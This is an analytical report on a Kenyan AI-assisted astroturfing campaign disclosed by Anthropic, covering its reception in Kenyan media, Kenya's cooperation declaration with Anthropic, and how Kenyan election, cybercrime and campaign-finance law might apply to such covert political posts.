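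A campaign like this may not need a mass audience to have an effect. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for those that can succeed without wide exposure. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025 about an influence business it had found among its customers, which used its accounts to build relationships with real users. The Kenyan operation used hashtags and batches of posts, so it looks more like an attempt to go viral, and the scale is a reasonable choice for it. But even a few dozen readers could have mattered if they included a journalist looking for public reaction to the tariff decision, an opposition official wondering whether the alliance was worth saving, or a client who wanted to see the minister praised.

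Researchers could test whether the posts could create a false impression of public opinion by showing one group of Kenyans a feed that includes the posts and another group the same feed without them. They would then ask both groups what they thought of Wandayi and the opposition, and what share of other Kenyans they believed agreed with them. Only Anthropic, the operator and whoever received the batches are likely to have the full set of posts.

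## Reactions in Kenya and the law on disguised political posts

Kenyan outlets gave Anthropic's findings very different headlines. Capital FM announced an AI plot to divide the opposition. Anthropic seems to have treated the attacks on the coalition as an addition to the praise of Wandayi, since the sentence Capital FM quoted about the coalition begins with "Additionally". The operation was one marketer ordering tweets in batches, and Capital FM's headline made it sound grander than that. The choice of headline is understandable, because more Kenyans probably care who runs against Ruto than about a tariff application that ended in June.

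Kagonye's article in The Standard, *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*, led with the minister and described a "pro-government operator" based in Kenya. That wording is firmer than Anthropic's judgment that the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. Techweez also used "pro-government propaganda" in its headline. It covered the praise of Wandayi before the attacks on the opposition, and explained the word "astroturfing".

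The technology site TechMoran went furthest. Its headline, *How Opiyo Wandayi Turned Claude AI Into a Political Megaphone* (Bwire, 2026), presents the minister as the person who used Claude, although the version printed above the article adds "Reportedly". Bwire wrote in the article that nothing established that Wandayi had operated Claude or commissioned the posts, so the headline has no support there. Anyone who saw only the headline on social media would have read an unfounded accusation against him.

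Capital FM and TechMoran both reported the low reach. In allAfrica's copy of the Capital FM story, the Category One rating is quoted near the end, before a passage on the lack of evidence of government involvement. Bwire wrote that the campaign had not broken out significantly into genuine public discussion, which is easier to defend than Anthropic's statement that it had reached no real people. Capital FM also warned that AI can produce "personalised messages" in large volumes, which is true in general, but Anthropic did not report that the Kenyan operator personalised anything.

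### Public statements and election preparedness

A news search for Wandayi and Gachagua found no statement from either about the operation. Capital FM and Bwire quoted nobody from Kenyatta's camp, the political parties, the government, the electoral commission or civil society, and no response from any of them is known. Some of them may have commented at a rally or on social media without a news site reporting it.

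Wandayi had little reason to speak, because a denial would have repeated the story. Gachagua had more to gain from speaking, since he could have presented himself as the victim of a covert campaign. But Anthropic had named no client and had said that the posts influenced nobody, so he had little to support that claim.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said that week that discussions on AI safety had gained momentum, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), published on 17 September. He credited a session between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a summit in Nairobi. His remarks are not known to have been a response to the operation.

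In mid-September, The Standard published another, broader article on the subject, Odongo's *Propaganda machine*. It called AI-generated propaganda a major threat to the 2027 election and said that bots, deepfakes and coordinated online campaigns were exposing gaps in election preparations. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Kenyan concern about them predates the case. The Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya's 2027 elections* described an AI-generated video in which Murkomen, the interior minister, seemed to call himself a failure and resign.

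Preparing for deepfakes would not have helped anyone deal with GTG-54004. Murkomen can deny speaking those words, and a technician can look for traces of editing, but nobody can disown the operator's posts because their supposed authors don't exist. To catch a similar campaign, an electoral commission would need to study how accounts behave together, or have an arrangement with the companies that can see this behavior.

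A law on disguised political posts would also need to leave honest campaigners alone, such as a party that drafts its own leaflets with Claude. Ombwak and Muchiri, who studied AI in Kenyan election campaigns, say parties in many democracies use tools such as predictive analytics and chatbots to find and address voters. They raise concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, but acknowledge that these tools make campaigns more efficient.

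### The Joint Declaration with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the Kenyan government on 22 September, twelve days after releasing its report. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, signed the Joint Declaration in New York during the United Nations General Assembly, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026).

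The declaration covers AI skills, research, responsible uses in the public sector, AI safety and evaluation, and applications in education and health. It commits neither side to much. Capital FM called it an umbrella framework under which ministries and agencies can develop their own programmes with Anthropic. The declaration's most definite terms are that Kenyan law will govern any government data these programmes use and that Kenya keeps its authority over its public data. The offices of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation.

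Diarra (2026), in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*, reported that neither this declaration nor another cooperation paper that Kenya signed in New York a day earlier included any funding. Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda was more concrete. According to Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership*, it runs for three years and gives government developers access to Claude, along with training, technical support and usage credits. Its health goals include eliminating cervical cancer.

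Capital FM's list of the areas of cooperation does not include elections or the misuse of Claude. Nyambura's article in The Standard, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, has a similar list. "AI safety and evaluation" is broad enough to include election misuse if both sides want it to. For instance, the electoral commission could ask Anthropic to tell it promptly about any campaign aimed at Kenyan voters. No such arrangement is known, and the full text of the declaration is not known to have been published.

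Whitehead (2026) noted in the headline of *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the signing came days after the threat report named Kenya. The talks began before the report, however, so the declaration may not have been a response to the operation. On 24 July, Lusige (2026), in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*, reported that Thigo had met Kelly and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley. They discussed healthcare, education, training for public servants and executives, and research on African priorities. Most of these subjects reappeared in the declaration.

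Kenya was therefore already seeking a partnership with Anthropic in the summer when the company probably closed the account behind a pro-government campaign. Anthropic still published the case less than two weeks before the signing, which counts against the suspicion that it protected a future partner. The finding of no government involvement did suit both Anthropic and Kenya, but no known evidence suggests that the talks influenced it.

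It is also unclear whether Anthropic told Kenyan officials about the operator before the case became public. Anthropic said only in general terms that it had shared intelligence with authorities. Telling Kenyan officials would have been delicate, because an official body was one of the possible clients.

### Malaysia's request for information

Malaysia's government reacted more formally to its own case in the same report. On 17 November, its communications ministry said in a written reply to a member of parliament that the country's communications regulator was seeking further information and an explanation from Anthropic, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a Danish version of an AFP report. The regulator would then decide what to do next. The ministry added that Malaysia was drafting a law on AI.

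The Malaysian case was easier for a government to take up because a Turkish company had targeted Malaysian voters. The Kenyan operator was, as far as anyone knows, a citizen or resident, and wrote in favour of the people who would have to ask the questions. The Malaysian request is awkward too, because the regulator now seeking answers is the one that the company had hoped would give it a contract.

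Even so, the example shows that a government can ask, and that a single member of parliament can make the government explain itself in public. A Kenyan opposition MP could put the same question to the interior or ICT minister, though none is known to have done so.

### False-information offences

Kenyan investigators who obtained the records would still have to decide what crime to look for. Suppose an influencer took money to post the operator's claim that Wandayi had saved families from a price rise, or that the opposition was finished, and did not disclose the payment. The post would be mostly opinion. Several Kenyan laws come close to covering such a post, but none fits it well.

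Article 33 of Kenya's constitution protects freedom of expression. The protection does not cover propaganda for war, incitement to violence, hate speech or some forms of advocacy of hatred, but there is no general exclusion for false statements. Parliament can limit the right further only if the limit is reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society, and a court must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

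Parliament tried to limit false speech in the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018. Section 22 makes it an offence to intentionally publish false, misleading or fictitious data with the intent that others treat it as authentic. The maximum penalty is a fine of Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both. Section 23 makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to publish information one knows to be false if it causes or is calculated to cause panic, chaos or violence, or is likely to discredit someone's reputation.

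Section 23 fits these posts poorly. Praise for a minister discredits nobody and causes no panic. A post about a crumbling coalition might embarrass Gachagua, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it was false and that its publisher knew it. By October the opposition leaders were working in separate groups, and a defence lawyer could use this to argue that the post was true.

Section 22 is more promising, because the word "fictitious" could describe the supposed citizen instead of the claim. On that reading, the crime would be inventing a satisfied electricity customer and wanting readers to think the customer was real. But the second part of the section ties its limits on expression to war, violence, hatred and harm to the rights or reputations of others. A court could well decide that fake gratitude for a tariff decision involves none of these. The argument is also weaker if a real influencer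 published the post under their own name, because the influencer exists, may agree with the text, and has hidden only the payment.

The operator may not have "published" anything. Anthropic saw the operator produce text but did not report who posted it on X. A prosecutor could try to argue that the operator aided the people who posted it, but would first need to show that those people committed an offence.

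The Bloggers Association of Kenya challenged the Act, including the two sections, after it became law in 2018. The association lost in the High Court in February 2020 and appealed. Whether prosecutors can still use the sections depends on the outcome of that appeal.

Ruto signed amendments to the Act in October 2025. They allow a government cybercrime committee to order a website or application blocked if it promotes illegal activity, terrorism, sexual content involving children, or extreme religious and cultic practices. This power applies to whole sites, so using it against fifty posts on X would cut off every other Kenyan who uses the platform. The amendments also widened the offence of cyber harassment, but within a week the High Court suspended parts of that provision while it heard a challenge. Harassment would be hard to prove here anyway, because the operator's posts were written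 for the public and not sent to Gachagua or Kenyatta.

The operator's advertising for shops may carry more legal risk than its political posts. Kenya's Consumer Protection Act of 2012 treats false, misleading or deceptive representations to consumers as an unfair practice. That rule could apply to a marketer who invents a satisfied customer to sell flour, but it does not cover invented voters.

### Election law and campaign money

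The undue influence provision of the Election Offences Act of 2016 covers fraud as well as force. It forbids using a trick or deception to induce someone to vote, or not to vote, for a candidate or party. Astroturfing is certainly a deception, but the difficulty is showing that its purpose was to influence votes. The operator's posts about Wandayi did not ask anyone to vote, and Wandayi was not known to be a candidate for anything. The claim that the opposition was collapsing is closer to the offence, because it could persuade people that voting for the coalition was pointless. A prosecutor would still have to connect a post from the summer of 2026 with a vote in August 2027.

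The same Act restricts the use of public resources for campaigning and bars governments from advertising their achievements during the election period. This would matter if the client was a ministry or State House. An anonymous post praising a tariff decision could be such an advertisement, paid for with public money but without the government's name on it. But the election period begins only with the commission's notice of the election, and its formal notice of the date came in September 2026, after Anthropic had closed the account. An official body that bought the same posts in June 2027 would be taking a much greater risk.

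Kenya also has rules for political messages, which the Communications Authority and the National Cohesion and Integration Commission issued before the 2017 election. Anyone who wants to send political text messages in bulk must get them approved in advance. Tweets don't need approval, and the rules for social media mainly cover hate speech, incitement and abusive language. As far as Anthropic's summary shows, the operator's posts contained none of these. The rules therefore restrict a party that sends honest bulk texts under its own name more than a marketer who pays thirty influencers to post.

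The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that Kenya had no explicit rules on political advertising made with AI. It described proposals to label such advertisements and to have parties disclose their use of AI. Neither proposal would have done much about GTG-54004. A label marking a post as AI-written would not tell readers that 49 others came from the same person, or that someone had paid for them.

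Campaign finance law is a better basis for challenging the posts. The Election Campaign Financing Act of 2013 requires candidates and parties to account for what they receive and spend. If a politician's team ordered the posts as part of a campaign, the operator's fee could be an expense the team had to report. The case would be much less clear if a businessperson paid without telling any politician. If the operator had no client, there would be nothing to report.

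This Act has hardly worked in practice. Parliament postponed it before the 2017 election. In 2021 the National Assembly rejected the commission's proposed spending limits and rules, so the 2022 campaign had no enforceable limits either. Limits would not have stopped an operation like this one, because the commission had proposed to let each presidential candidate spend about Sh4.4 billion, while making a topic trend for a day costs at most Sh50,000 through the network that Amnesty's informant John described. The duty to report even small amounts of spending is more relevant to covert posts.

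### The AI bill

Kenya's AI Bill 2026 would regulate the technology itself. Byaruhanga criticised it in *Kenya Doesn’t Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, an essay for the African digital-rights group CIPESA. The bill was still a proposal when he wrote, and it is not known to have become law since.

Byaruhanga's main complaint is that the bill creates no independent authority with the power to stop an AI system or order changes to it. He also objects that the bill does not cover the algorithms that choose what people see on TikTok, Instagram, X, YouTube and Facebook. Kenya has 18.4 million social media users, and most of them do not think of their feeds as AI. He cites a 2022 investigation by Odanga Madung, who found that TikTok's recommendations had spread election disinformation in Kenya much further than the posts could have spread on their own.

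For a campaign like GTG-54004, the second gap matters more. The success of the operator's posts depended on whether X showed them to strangers. A law that required X to explain why a hashtag was trending, or to keep records for an election regulator, would cover the part of the operation that Anthropic could not see.

A power to halt AI systems would be less useful. Suspending Claude in Kenya because one marketer had misused it would cut off everyone else who uses it there, and the marketer could switch to another model. Byaruhanga says 42.1 per cent of surveyed internet-using adults in Kenya use AI tools, reportedly the highest rate in the world, so a suspension would affect many people.

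### The danger to critics, and the case for disclosure

Many Kenyans have reason to fear the obvious remedy, a broader offence of spreading false or misleading political content, because the authorities have used cybercrime law against people who criticised them. In November 2024 prosecutors charged a university student with publishing false information over an image that seemed to show a funeral procession for Ruto. In 2025 the software developer Rose Njeri built a tool that helped Kenyans object to that year's finance bill. *Weaponising the feed* (2025), in Malaysia's The Star, reports that she was "thrown in jail" and targeted by an online smear campaign. Prosecutors accused her of interfering with a computer system, and a magistrate dismissed the charge in June 2025.

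Njeri's case did not involve false information, so repealing Sections 22 and 23 would not have protected her. It supports Byaruhanga's more general argument that the behaviour of the enforcers matters more than the wording of the law. He points out that the security services and the Communications Authority, which once suspended the messaging app Telegram, would help to enforce any new AI law. He also cites the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, which documented at least 82 abductions and enforced disappearances of digital organisers after the June 2024 protests.

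According to TechCabal (2025), the Communications Authority and the police have a legal duty to protect the public from harmful information while preserving freedom of expression. This balance is difficult for any agency, and harder when the harmful information makes the government look good. Officials could prosecute a critic for an exaggerated meme but ignore fifty fake personas thanking a minister. Nation has reported that Mary Wachuka is suing four of Ruto's aides for compensation over the failed purchase of a digital propaganda system. Her claims are only allegations, but they are a reason for caution about who decides what counts as propaganda.

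A false-information offence would also make judges rule on how much credit Wandayi deserved and whether the opposition was finished, which are hard questions for fact-checkers.

A disclosure rule avoids both questions. It would require anyone who pays for political posts to put their name on them, whatever the posts say. A paid post saying "Wandayi stopped the price rise" would be an offence only if it did not name the payer. The rule would not apply to people who post without being paid, such as the student with the funeral picture. It would also be easier to defend under the constitution because it is less restrictive than banning the speech itself.

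Disclosure also has risks for critics. A protest movement might pay a designer with small donations, and naming the donors could expose them to the same people who abducted organisers in 2024. Parliament could reduce this danger by exempting small sums, keeping donors' names out of the public notice and using fines instead of prison terms. But influencers have worked for about Sh1,000 per campaign, so an exemption that covered a protest group's designer would also cover most of them. The threshold would have to apply to the client's total spending on a campaign, not to each influencer's pay.

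It would also have to place the main duty on the client and the organiser. Influencers in WhatsApp groups often don't know who is paying them, and they are the easiest people to arrest. An investigation that began with them could trace their mobile payments back to the source, but only if the investigators were willing to find out who that was. The choice of enforcer therefore matters as much here as it does for the broader offences. The electoral commission is more independent of the government than the police are, but it will also be running a general election in August 2027, and it has never fully enforced the existing campaign finance law.
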